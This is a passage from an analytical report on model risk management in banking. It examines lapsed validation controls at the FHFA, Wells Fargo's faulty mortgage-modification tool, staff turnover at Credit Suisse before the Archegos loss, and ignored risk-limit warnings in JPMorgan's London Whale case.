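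The official agreed that the office needed periodic validation but did not think the gap since 2022 was excessive, given the relative risk of its models. The banks use their models to make investment and hedging decisions, while the office uses its own only as a benchmark for theirs. The official added that the office compares its results with each bank's before that bank's annual examination, which partly checks the office's models too.

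This defence has some merit. Three years is not a long gap for a low-risk model, and a large disagreement with a bank would presumably make somebody look for the cause. But if both models share a mistaken assumption, they will agree even though both are wrong. The office also checks the banks' models, so relying on them to check its own is circular. The bigger weakness is that nobody had written the judgment down. The inventory contained no risk ratings, and the official conceded that the office had no documented risk-based schedule. There is no sign that anyone decided in 2022 that this model could wait until, say, 2026.

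Staff had once reviewed procedures, updated the inventory and backtested the prepayment models, but these controls lapsed. The office had never properly established risk ratings or a validation schedule. Gaps in its written procedures probably made the lapses easier. The procedures did not cover inventory maintenance, validation or performance tracking, so when staff stopped this work, they broke none of the office's own rules and nothing appeared as overdue. In 2025 the auditors made findings similar to both of those from 2014.

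Other controls worked well. The auditors examined seven of the office's 22 changes to its own models, and staff had followed the change procedure in all seven, though the written version dated from 2006. The auditors also examined six of the 21 requests from banks to change their models, and the office had evaluated all six and answered on time. The samples were small, and the auditors chose the seven changes to cover different types, so the results do not give a compliance rate for the rest.

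A bank must by law get the FHFA's approval before it changes its model, and it notices if no answer comes. A change to the office's own model also needs a sign-off before staff can use it. But if nobody revalidates a model, everyone can carry on as before. Record-keeping also got less attention when the work was internal. The official described a less formal culture for work that stayed inside the division, and the office had started its improvements with the documents it sends outside. Of 18 internal reports and memoranda in the auditors' sample, six lacked evidence of at least one required review.

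The auditors reported a higher risk of undetected errors but found no wrong results. In March 2025 the inspector general had also published an audit concluding that the division's oversight of the banks' market risk modelling was sufficient. The case is therefore good evidence that checks can lapse without anyone deciding to end them, but it provides little evidence about how much harm follows.

The FHFA accepted all three of the auditors' recommendations. It promised to fix its record-keeping and its tracking of banks' requests by 28 February 2026, and its inventory, validation and performance tracking by 31 August. On 1 March, FHFA OIG still listed all three recommendations as open. By 1 September, FHFA OIG's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2026) no longer listed the two due in February but still listed the main one, due in August. That was one day after the deadline, so the FHFA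 may have missed the date, or it may have finished the work and been waiting for the inspector general to review it.

Even a closed recommendation is weak evidence that a control will last, because the inspector general closes recommendations based on the agency's own materials and statements. In 2019 the inspector general closed two recommendations about FHFA employees' travel benefits, then reopened both after testing whether the agency had carried them out.

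### Wells Fargo's mortgage-modification tool

When a borrower falls behind, a bank can modify the loan, for example by reducing the payments, instead of foreclosing on the home. Wells Fargo used a software tool to help decide who qualified for a modification. The tool's formulas overstated the attorneys' fees in a foreclosure, so the bank turned away some borrowers who should have qualified. This error would have occurred even in a stable economy, because it was not caused by drift.

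In August 2018 Wells Fargo disclosed that it had denied or not offered loan modifications to about 625 qualified customers, and had completed foreclosures in about 400 of those cases. The bank said at the time that the error had lasted from 2010 until it fixed it in late 2015, according to AP's *Wells Fargo says mistake contributed to foreclosures*. It had set aside $8 million for the people affected.

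By November, an expanded internal review had found a related error, and the bank had raised its count to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures, according to WFAE (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the affected accounts had been in foreclosure between 15 March 2010 and 30 April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces consumer finance law, later found that Wells Fargo had learned of the fault in late 2013, although these filings give the impression that it went unnoticed for years. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank reviewed the problem and concluded that it did not hurt borrowers' chances of a modification, but tried to correct the fee calculation anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications.

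The CFPB counted about 3,200 affected mortgage accounts and $77.2 million in compensation. Its count includes several kinds of incorrect outcomes, including wrongful foreclosures, so it may be broader than the bank's count of 870. The CFPB dates the error from "at least 2011", while the bank's filing dates it from March 2010. Wells Fargo accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

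Monitoring overall approval rates would probably not have caught the error. The bank's count of 870 customers averages about nine a month over eight years, and the CFPB's higher count averages fewer than 40 a month. A reviewer who took a few dozen refused applications and recalculated the fees from lawyers' actual bills would have had a much better chance of finding it. If the reviewer had repeated this test after the attempted repair, the bank could have learned more than two years earlier that the repair had failed.

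The public record does not establish that Wells Fargo once ran such checks and then stopped. In its *Consent Order* (2021), the OCC found that the bank had failed to "fully implement and maintain" adequate practices. That wording fits a control that was never properly built at least as well as one that lapsed. The OCC blamed weak independent oversight for the bank's failure to detect wrong decisions in time, and found that internal auditors had not covered every aspect of problems the bank already knew about. It also fined the bank $250 million, partly for violating an earlier order (OCC, 2021).

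The OCC ordered Wells Fargo to evaluate its modification tools every quarter and test them after each change. It lifted the order in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*.

### Automated validation and event triggers

Many banks do not seem to be hiring more validators to clear backlogs. In 2026 the trade publication Risk.net surveyed 44 banks and found that model risk teams were taking on more AI work with flat resources. Its article *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports complaints that scarce staff spend time on models of limited importance. A bank that cannot add staff can spend fewer hours on each validation or validate less often.

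McKinsey, which advises banks on automation projects, estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50% by running standard tests and drafting reports. A typical bank may save less. If the invented bank had saved 30% of its hours from the start, it would have first fallen behind in year four instead of year one. With a 50% saving, it would have kept up until year eight, after which growth in the number of models would have used up the gain.

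Automated validation mostly repeats tests that somebody chose earlier. At Wells Fargo, a program that recalculated every refusal using the lawyers' bills could have found the error quickly, but one that checked the tool's results against the tool's own formulas would have missed it every time. Somebody still has to ask whether the test is the right one, which is the hardest part of validation to automate.

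Some banks are also replacing scheduled reviews with event-triggered ones. McKinsey cites this change as an example of how banks now treat their lower-risk models. The trigger might be a change to the model, a new use for it or a monitoring figure that crosses its limit. The modelling office's record partly supports this approach, because the checks its staff kept doing were those prompted by a request or a change.

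But a trigger works only if someone is measuring. The modelling office had suspended its backtesting, so a rule to revalidate after bad backtesting results would never have taken effect. A portfolio with few defaults may also give no signal for years, as in the earlier example, where the average wait was six years. And some faults involve no event, such as a formula that was wrong from the start.

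Wells Fargo staff noticed the problem in late 2013, which was a trigger of sorts, but the review that followed reached the wrong conclusion. An event can start a review but doesn't improve its quality. For models with event triggers, a bank should also set a maximum interval, after which it reviews the model even if nothing has happened. The OCC's order to Wells Fargo combined event triggers with a maximum interval, though a much shorter one than most low-risk models need.

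### Whether risk ranking cures the backlog or hides it

Most of these changes depend on ranking models by risk, so that the important ones get more frequent and thorough reviews. KPMG's *Sustaining model risk management excellence amid deregulations* advises banks to set the frequency and scope of validation by risk tier. It suggests banks could automate some or all of the validation of lower-tier models, or give it to junior staff.

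The complaints in the Risk.net survey support the same conclusion, but they are opinions from banks that would like less work. A review that finds nothing looks excessive afterwards, and nineteen out of twenty reviews at the hypothetical bank find nothing.

The case for ranking models by risk holds regardless of those complaints. Suppose the invented bank stops growing at 483 models and still has staff for 100 validations a year. If it treats all models alike, each waits 4.8 years between reviews. Now suppose 100 of the models are high-risk, meaning that a fault in one costs ten times as much per year as a fault in one of the rest. The bank could use 50 validations a year to review those models every two years and use the other 50 on the remaining 383, which would wait 7.7 years between reviews.

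If faults are equally likely in every model and last until the next review, the average fault lasts half the review interval. Ranking models by risk would change that average from 2.4 years to one year for high-risk models and 3.8 years for the others. Weighted by cost, total damage would fall by about 26% with no extra validators. If the bank accidentally swaps some high-risk models with low-risk ones, ranking still does better than equal intervals until about 34 of the 100 high-risk models are in the wrong tier.

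But ratings can go out of date. A bank may rate a model as low-risk because it covers a small trial, and the trial may then grow into a large part of the bank's lending. If validators reconsider the rating only when they review the model, the mistake can last for most of 7.7 years, because the low rating postpones the review that would correct it. KPMG recommends reassessing ratings periodically and after significant events, which would solve this problem if banks did it. Reassessing a rating takes much less work than a validation, but it is also a scheduled task that nobody is waiting for, so it can lapse in the same way. McKinsey adds that a single rating can understate a model's risk when several departments use the model for different purposes.

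Ranking models by risk can hide a backlog as well as reduce it. If the high-risk models are spread evenly through the invented bank's inventory, the number of overdue models drops from 183 to about 59 on the day the new intervals take effect, before anyone has tested any of them. A board that sees only the overdue count would think the bank had solved two thirds of its problem. It should also see when validators last tested each model, since a policy change cannot alter those dates.

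On balance, ranking models by risk seems clearly better than setting equal revalidation intervals that the bank cannot keep, provided the bank rates the models before it needs the ratings to excuse a missed validation. The modelling office instead defended the gap in validation by saying the models were low-risk, though it had never rated them.

A bank can also test whether the models in its low-risk tier are in fact low-risk. It could use 20 of the 50 low-tier reviews it carries out each year to fully validate models chosen at random, whatever their due dates. If validators find no serious fault in those 20, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the tier's models have one. After three years and 60 clean reviews, that limit falls to about 5%. If validators find serious faults, the bank should shorten the review interval for the whole tier, even though many of its models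 will then be overdue again.

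## What is lost when the people who know a model leave

A bank can employ enough validators to keep to its validation schedule and still have nobody who understands a particular model. Documentation that meets the ECB's standard lets a successor rebuild the model but is less help in judging it, because the original team never documented much of what it knew.

### What the documents leave out

The small-firm model adds 0.7 to the score for a missed payment. Its documentation should record how the developer estimated that number and from which loans. Suppose the developer left out loans from one regional branch network because staff there had recorded late payments inconsistently. The file may list the exclusion but not the reason. Even if it includes the reason, it may not name the colleague who understands the branches' records.

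Suppose also that the validator noticed the model predicting too few defaults among firms less than two years old. The validator accepted this error because the head of small-firm lending agreed to keep such firms below 5% of new loans. In the validation report, the validator recommended monitoring young firms but didn't mention the agreement.

Developers usually write documentation to get a model approved, so they have little reason to dwell on their doubts or on the alternatives they rejected. Records can also disappear when people leave, as they did at the FHFA's modelling office, where some evidence of reviews was in the email of former staff.

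When a bank buys a model, the people who know it may never have worked at the bank. The Risk Management Association asked 100 senior risk managers, mostly at North American banks, where vendors' documentation fell short (RMA, 2024). The most common answer, from 70%, was the model's assumptions and limitations, and asking the vendor directly rarely helped. A bank in this position lacks the reasons for the vendor's assumptions from the start, rather than losing them when staff leave.

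### Three departures

The developer of the small-firm model leaves in year two. The model runs as before, and the validator still remembers the problem with the branch records. But if the validator is busy when a new developer refits the model, the new developer may include those branches and find that missed payments now seem to matter less, which would look like drift.

In year four the validator leaves. The replacement reads in the report that young firms need monitoring, and finds very few defaults among them because the bank lends to so few.

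The head of small-firm lending leaves in year five. The successor has a growth target, discovers an informal 5% limit on young firms and asks the new validator what it is for. Nobody knows, and the default figures look fine, so the successor drops the limit. Each person has acted reasonably, but the bank is now using the model heavily on the firms its first validator thought it was wrong about.

The first departure did little damage because two other people still knew part of the model's history. The loss is hard to notice because departures cause the bank little trouble until the last person who knew that history leaves.

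### How likely is it that anyone remains?

If 15% of staff leave each year, about 44% of a team remains after five years (0.85⁵). The chance that the developer, the validator and the head of lending all remain is about 9% (0.44³). The chance that all three have left is about 17% (0.56³), so the bank has an 83% chance of still being able to ask at least one of them.

This calculation assumes that everyone has the same 15% chance of leaving each year, however long they have been there, and that one departure does not make another more likely. It also counts people as remaining if they have moved to another department and forgotten the details.

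The assumption that people leave independently of one another is probably the least realistic, because a hiring boom or a round of cuts affects everybody at once. Freddie Mac's voluntary turnover in September 2022 was three times its 2020 level, according to *OIG*, a Government Executive article on a paper by the FHFA's inspector general.

Suppose a bank has an even chance of five calm years, with 5% annual turnover, or five turbulent ones, with 35%. On average, about 44% of staff remain after five years. But the chance that all three people who know a model have left is about 35%, twice what it would be if people left independently. The chance that all three remain also rises, to about 23%. A bank that has had good retention for a while may therefore underestimate how quickly it could lose everyone who knows a model.

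### Do organisations forget?

Economists who study this question treat experience as a stock that wears away:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + q(t)

E is the organisation's accumulated experience, q is the experience it gained in the latest period, and λ is the share of earlier experience it keeps from one period to the next, so if λ is 1 it loses none.

The best-known case is American shipbuilding in the Second World War, when yards needed less and less labour to build each ship as they gained experience. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) concluded that knowledge gained through production is lost rapidly, so a yard's total past output overstates how much knowledge it retains.

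In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) disputes this. He rebuilt the data on the same ships from primary records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, possibly zero. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) had already questioned how much the yards learned. Some of the apparent learning came from better equipment and lower quality. At Calship, one of the largest yards, output per worker rose along with capital per worker, while quality fell, judging by the ships' risk of serious fractures.

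Researchers have had a similar dispute about aircraft factories. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas. They found that parts shortages, strikes and similar disruptions explained most of the cost increases that earlier researchers had attributed to forgetting. Costs rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had taken over on the production line during the strikes, so the line still had people who knew the work.

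None of this establishes what happens when particular people leave for good. Most earlier studies had data only on whole organisations, so they could not distinguish knowledge that left with departing workers from knowledge that faded in those who stayed. David and Brachet (2011) could separate the two in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* because they knew which paramedic had answered each ambulance call. They analysed about 140,000 calls to injured patients in Mississippi from 2001 to 2005 and measured performance by the time until the patient reached hospital.

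The ambulance companies kept about 70% of the value of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves about a quarter of it after a year. Paramedics who stayed kept about 77% of the value of their experience each quarter. When a paramedic left, the company kept about 37% of the value of that paramedic's experience. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills.

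They also tested whether a company's hiring and departure rates could stand in for this detail. When they compared each area only with itself over time, the rates explained almost nothing. Two companies can have the same turnover even if one lost a veteran and the other a recent recruit. If a bank reports only its turnover rate to the board, the board can't tell which kind of employee left.

The damage was smaller than it sounds in percentages. A 50% increase in a paramedic's experience cut about 40 seconds from calls that averaged 36 minutes, so a company that lost most of its experience might not become much slower.

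A paramedic in the study handled about 18 injury calls a quarter and could relearn by practising, while a model validator may see a given model only once in three years. Practice also can't recover the reason for the 5% limit on young firms. But somebody could have written that reason down in a sentence, which isn't possible with a paramedic's skill. This research is decent evidence that departures can harm an organisation more than fading skills do, but weak evidence of how much a bank loses when a validator leaves.

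### Staffing surveys

Surveys of banks show a persistent shortage of validators. RMA found that banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people working on internal validation. Respondents thought they needed an average of 18 more, which puts them about 14% short of their ideal. This figure is better read as an opinion than as a measurement, because every department would like more staff.

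The 2026 edition, ProSight (2026), found banks of all sizes still short of staff, though it predates the April 2026 guidance, which may reduce the work on low-risk models. When asked what prevented them from expanding validation, 69% of respondents cited cost and 55% cited talent, almost the same as in 2024. In an earlier RMA survey of 62 banks, conducted during the pandemic's wave of resignations, 72% cited talent and 63% cited cost, according to American Banker's *Talent gap poses challenge as banks seek to validate their models*. The samples differ, but the change suggests that the shortage now has more to do with budgets than with a lack of qualified people.

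*Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), from Risk.net, reports that one large American bank has between 2,500 and 4,999 models. If such a bank had 115 validators, each would have at least 22 models to know. RMA's *Model Risk Management Survey* (2023) reports a 2022 median of two model developers for every validator, so one validator may also have to remember what several departed developers knew.

These surveys measure only whether posts are filled, though, so a bank could replace ten experienced validators with ten graduates and report no shortage.

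### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos, which managed the trader Bill Hwang's fortune, used swaps, contracts under which the bank paid it the gains on chosen shares and collected the losses. Archegos deposited margin to cover losses it could not pay, but the margin was far too small when the main shares it had bet on fell sharply in one week.

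Credit Suisse used a statistical model to estimate how much it could lose on each client, and also calculated its losses in set scenarios, such as a 30% fall in share prices. By August 2020 the model's estimate for Archegos was about $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Staff distrusted the model because a new method introduced that January had made its results erratic, but the scenario losses were also more than three times their limit.

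Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for the bank's board after more than 80 interviews, shows that 37 of the 94 managing directors in the bank's risk department in 2019 had left by the end of March 2021. About 80% of the new managing directors came from internal promotions. In the American part of the business that served hedge funds, headcount fell by 44% between 2015 and 2020.

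That business had its own risk team, the first line of defence. In the United States, the team had nine people in January 2017 and eight in January 2021, with four directors on both dates. But by 2021 one of its two managing directors had left, two junior associates had joined, and most people with senior titles had less experience than had once been customary. One employee called the process "juniorization". The analyst who covered Archegos was responsible for about 100 clients.

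The head of the team died in an accident in February 2020. Management replaced him with an executive who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the trading platform, had never worked in risk and had looked after Archegos as a client. He was the team's only managing director in the country, so he had to learn the job mainly from more junior colleagues.

The lawyers link several failures to this loss of experience. The staff who remained lacked the know-how or the authority to resist pressure from the business and its clients. American risk staff missed deadlines and fell behind on their analyses. Under the new head, the team demanded less of Archegos, and later. In February 2021, for example, the credit risk department, part of the second line, wanted another $1 billion in margin, but the bank settled for $500 million.

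Other failures were management decisions that an experienced team might also have made, or been unable to stop. In 2019 the bank cut the margin on Archegos's new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5% after Archegos pointed to a competitor's lower rates. The bank had the right to demand more margin on three days' notice but never used it. It raised Archegos's limits while downgrading the client's credit rating. It also declined to spend about $150,000 on a technical fix that would have stopped margin from shrinking as a share of a growing position, although Archegos would have had to agree to the change.

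Turnover is hard to separate from management choices, because most of the risk managing directors who left did not leave by choice. Managers chose to cut costs, and the cuts removed people who might have objected to later decisions. The lawyers declined to speculate on whether acting earlier would have reduced the loss.

In 2017 the bank waived an automatic margin surcharge on Archegos's ordinary share portfolio, which bet heavily on rising prices, because Archegos's swaps bet on falling prices and offset the risk. By the end of February 2020 the swaps no longer did so, yet nobody restored the surcharge. The team's head died that same month, but the lapse doesn't seem to be a case of forgetting. The team had begun a weekly report on the balance between the shares and the swaps when the bank granted the waiver, so the reason for the waiver was on record and staff could see that it no longer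 held.

The bank had also kept the credit risk analyst who had covered Malachite, a hedge fund whose default cost the bank $214 million in March 2020, and he now covered Archegos. Internal auditors drew lessons from Malachite that also applied to Archegos, including the danger of margin that does not adjust as risk grows. The analyst and his supervisor raised concerns about Archegos, and in September 2020 the analyst wrote that everyone he would trust to "have a backbone" had left the business's risk team. More senior risk managers did not back the two men with any urgency.

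The case is therefore better evidence that departures weaken effective challenge than that they erase knowledge. The people who knew enough to object lacked the standing to be heard, but the person who had it was new to risk management and close to the client.

Some of the oversight had lapsed. The business's risk team had once been strong, and its senior risk committee stopped meeting in 2020. Other controls were never properly built, so their absence can't be blamed on staff leaving. In October 2020, internal auditors found about 1,000 breaches of client limits still open across the bank's trading products, with no established deadlines for fixing them.

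The report's main weakness is that the bank commissioned it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in Risk.net, criticises the lawyers for not addressing who reviewed the quarterly risk reports that American rules required a board or chief executive to examine. The lawyers may have given too much weight to junior staffing and too little to the top of the bank. There is less reason to doubt the numbers of departures on these grounds.

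### When a newcomer sees more

Long experience can also weaken oversight. Credit Suisse's risk staff took comfort from their long relationship with Archegos and its record of always paying on time. A newcomer might have paid more attention to the size of the positions. People who review the same colleagues or clients for years can come to see things their way, a problem often called capture. To limit this, American law has since 2002 required the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over the role after five years.

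A newcomer can also find errors that an incumbent has overlooked. Suppose any competent validator has a 50% chance of finding each of a model's faults at first review. A validator who returns three years later will probably check the same things in the same way, and might find only 10% of the faults they missed, leaving 45% of the original faults undetected. A new validator with good records might find half of the missed faults, leaving 25%. Even a poorly briefed one who finds 30% of them would leave only 35%.

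These rates are invented, and the case for rotation depends on them. If the returning validator would also find 30% of the missed faults, replacing that validator with a poorly briefed newcomer gains nothing. The calculation also covers only faults that a reviewer can find by examining the model. A newcomer can spot a wrong formula or an unrepresentative sample, perhaps more easily than the person who approved it, but cannot check an unwritten agreement about young firms.

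Turnover is therefore most likely to help when one reviewer leaves at a time and the replacement has comparable skill, good records and no ties to the business. It does most harm when several senior people leave together and the bank replaces them with juniors or someone from sales, and Credit Suisse made both kinds of replacement.

Planned rotation can also remove people who know the model. If the bank in the retention example always replaces the validator within five years, and the old validator leaves the bank, the chance that nobody from the original three remains rises from 17% to 31%. If the old validator instead moves to another group of models and stays available for questions, the bank gets a fresh reviewer and the chance stays at 17%, as long as the old validator is no more likely to quit than before. The two validators should also go through every waiver and informal limit together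 before the handover, so the new one can ask why each exists while somebody still knows.

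## Warnings that stop being acted on

In August 2020, Credit Suisse's model estimated the possible loss on Archegos at more than 25 times the limit, but the bank kept Archegos as a client. A better model would not have helped much, because the bank already had the warning. People usually attribute a failure to respond to warnings to fatigue, but they use that word for at least three processes that each need a different remedy.

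People become less attentive when they watch something for a long time. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer circle a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. This decline occurs in individuals, and rest largely reverses it.

People also miss true cases more often when those cases are rare, even at the start of a shift. This too is a property of individuals, but the institution influences how rare true cases are because it sets the rules that generate alerts.

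Organisations learn to tolerate breaches that have had no consequences. If a trading desk exceeds a limit eight times and nothing bad happens, its managers may come to treat the limit as a rough guide. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. New staff learn from their colleagues which limits matter, so the habit can outlast everyone who started it.

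A bank can use its records to partly distinguish these processes. If reviewers' attention is failing, they miss more late in a shift. If the problem is that true alerts are rare, they miss more among the types of alert that are seldom true. If the bank tolerates breaches, staff log the warnings correctly and then change nothing.

### Why people miss rare cases

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find target objects in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% of the images did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes this rise in misses as fourfold and notes that the effect appears in simpler tasks too, such as finding a letter T among Ls.

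The effect extends beyond laboratory volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards became rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. But these figures don't measure the effect of rarity, because they aren't compared with the same people's miss rates for common targets.

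Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people searching for a common target and a rare one in the same session missed the rarer one more often. Tiredness or general inattention wouldn't explain this, because either should affect both targets about equally. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Both results could be right if rarity makes a task dull and also leads people to expect nothing. The cause matters to a bank because breaks may help with mind wandering but won't change an expectation that is correct 99 times out of 100.

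It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to bank alerts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on prolonged watching used brief signals, whereas a radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary. An analyst reviewing a payment alert has even more time, can ask for documents and usually has to write down a reason for closing the case, which should reduce misses. But an analyst who wrongly closes an alert may never learn of the mistake, while volunteers in these experiments usually find out whether they were right.

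### What a false-alert rate does to a review team

Suppose a bank's monitoring system generates 10,000 alerts, and 100 of them (1%) involve real crime. Analysts would catch 93 of those 100 if they missed 7% of them, and 70 if they missed 30%.

The bank's records would hardly show the difference. In both cases the team reviews all 10,000 alerts, perhaps on time. If it never escalates a false alert, it escalates 0.93% of alerts at the lower miss rate and 0.70% at the higher one. A manager who noticed the drop could easily attribute it to less crime.

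Bank analysts seem to close most alerts without filing a report. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that represents large American banks and wanted lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. This isn't quite a false-alert rate, because several alerts can lead to one report, and a report is only a suspicion.

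An alert system can also make people less watchful about whatever it does not flag. A bank employee, for example, may treat a payment as clean because no alert appeared. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed about 3%. Some students also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call both errors automation bias. Results from students in a simulator are weak evidence about professionals, but people who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face a similar temptation.

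Automation bias occurs in individuals, but an institution can strengthen it. If a manager has to justify every investigation that did not begin with an alert, staff will soon stop opening investigations without one.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of the bank's spare deposits. From 2006 it also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the perceived risk that companies will default. The net face value of its derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. The trades moved market prices so much that rivals nicknamed the trader behind them the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

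The best account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), based on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. It counts more than 330 breaches of the Chief Investment Office's risk limits and loss advisories between 1 January and 30 April 2012.

| Warning | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to a 0.01-point rise in the cost of insuring against default | Over its limit from 6 January | Risk staff criticised the measure and sought a higher limit, and the head of the office called the limit outdated. Nobody approved an increase, and the traders kept buying |
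| Value-at-risk, the loss to expect on a bad day | Over its limit from 16 January | The bank raised the limit temporarily and replaced the model |
| Comprehensive risk measure, the possible loss over a year of severe stress | $6.3 billion, reported on 2 March | The office's market risk chief told the traders it looked like "garbage" |
| Sensitivity to a 10% rise in the same insurance cost | Over its limit from 22 March | The head of the office stopped trading the next day, but the bank kept the existing positions |
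| Advisory on losses over five days | Exceeded on 26 March | No serious investigation |
| Loss in imagined market crises | Over its limit from 29 March | The breach continued through April |

By 17 April the portfolio was more than ten times over the limit in the first row and had been in breach for 71 days.

The $6.3 billion figure is close to the actual loss partly by coincidence. It was an estimate of losses in a very bad year, not a forecast, and the traders bought a great deal more after the date it covered. It was still a good reason to examine the portfolio, especially because the estimate had more than tripled in seven weeks.

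The advisory on five-day losses was weaker than it looked. If one day's loss exceeded the one-day limit, the bank left that day out of the five-day total, supposedly to avoid penalising the same loss twice. Both limits were $70 million. If the portfolio had lost $80 million on Monday and $15 million on each of the next four days, the bank would have counted only $60 million of the $140 million loss and recorded no five-day breach.

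### The new value-at-risk model

The portfolio pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, for four days from 16 January. Notices went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and other senior managers. On 23 January, Dimon and the chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time staff expected a new model to be ready. Each replied to the request with "I approve". Dimon later said he could usually make such decisions in seconds, on his risk team's recommendation.

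Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, built the new value-at-risk model. He had never designed one before. The traders' manager told him to "keep the pressure on" the staff reviewing it. The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it to figures from 27 January, when the old model gave $132 million and the new one gave $66 million. This ended the breach without the traders reducing their positions. By 6 April the new model gave $68 million and the old one would have given $192 million.

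Before they approved the model, the reviewers found that Hagan's process relied on spreadsheets and manual entry, which made errors likely. They asked for a plan to automate it, but nobody set a deadline, checked on progress or finished the work. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and examined any differences, but in this case it did very little backtesting. Hagan said he never got the money for a proper database, so on some days he spent hours typing data into several spreadsheets.

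The bank's task force later found that one formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. This halved the measured change and probably lowered value-at-risk. The model also contained a component that the reviewers had never approved. The bank went back to the old model in May.

The new model would have needed a lower limit even if it had been accurate. Staff recommended lowering the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million, but the bank postponed the change because it was reviewing all the office's limits. Because the new model halved the measured risk, leaving the limit at $95 million had about the same effect as doubling it under the old model.

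The supervisor, the OCC, received misleading reassurance and real warnings. In late January the bank told the OCC that the office planned to shrink the portfolio, and in February and March it left important figures for the office out of its standard reports. But the bank also sent the OCC routine notices of the limit breaches as they happened, and told it in advance that the new model would cut the office's value-at-risk by 44%. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that the OCC asked about either at the time.

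### Fatigue or a motive to silence the warning?

The traders and their managers were watching the warnings closely, not tuning them out from fatigue. In December 2011 the manager who oversaw the portfolio had proposed cutting the office's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines required capital, by $13 billion, with more than half of the cut coming from model changes. When value-at-risk reached its limit, staff exchanged emails about the new model within hours or days. When the portfolio crossed a limit that the head of the office considered important, she halted trading the next day.

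The bank had legitimate reasons to doubt the old model. Its losses should have exceeded its value-at-risk on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said they never had in the previous year. If trading days were independent, an accurate model would produce such a year less than once in 300,000 years. They aren't independent, but the old model probably did overstate risk. The 0.01-point measure was also crude, because it assumed that the cost of insuring strong and weak companies would rise by the same amount.

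Neither criticism explains why the warnings were getting worse. The old model's estimate of the portfolio's value-at-risk had risen from $76 million on 21 December to $93 million in early January. A model that consistently overstates risk will still show when risk increases. The honest response would have been to correct the model, adjust the limit to match, and ask why the traders were taking more risk.

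Tolerance of past breaches also contributed, mostly among senior managers. Bank policy required a business that broke a limit to reduce its position immediately unless it got an exception, but Dimon and others described limits as prompts for a conversation. The office broke its stress limits eight times in the first half of 2011, sometimes for weeks, and later that year the portfolio made about $400 million on one bet. Between 2009 and 2011, the office did not review whether its limits were adequate. When a colleague told the head of the office about the 0.01-point breach, she answered that she had "no memory of this limit".

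Most of the failure therefore seems to have come from a motive to silence the warning, in an institution where breaches were already routine. There is little evidence that individuals had grown tired of warnings, except possibly at the OCC, whose examiners may not have been reading the reports. This judgment is less certain because four central figures from the London office refused interviews, so investigators had to infer their motives from emails, calls and the bank's notes of its own interviews.

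Part of this was a lapse, since the bank had a working process for reviewing models and bypassed much of it under pressure. But effective challenge had probably never existed in the office. It had no chief risk officer until January 2012, and never had the limits on position size that JPMorgan's investment bank used for the same contracts. Its senior market risk officer believed that his job was to describe risk and that the head of the office was responsible for enforcing limits.

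### TD Bank's unwatched transactions

TD Bank's American business neglected warnings for a different reason, the cost of reviewing them. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which covers January 2014 to October 2023. The bank's monitoring system was largely rule-based. Staff wrote about 40 scenarios, such as deposits above a certain amount within five days, and the system raised an alert when a customer's activity matched one. The system did not learn these rules from data, so the case shows how a bank can neglect alerts and thresholds but not how a learned model drifts.

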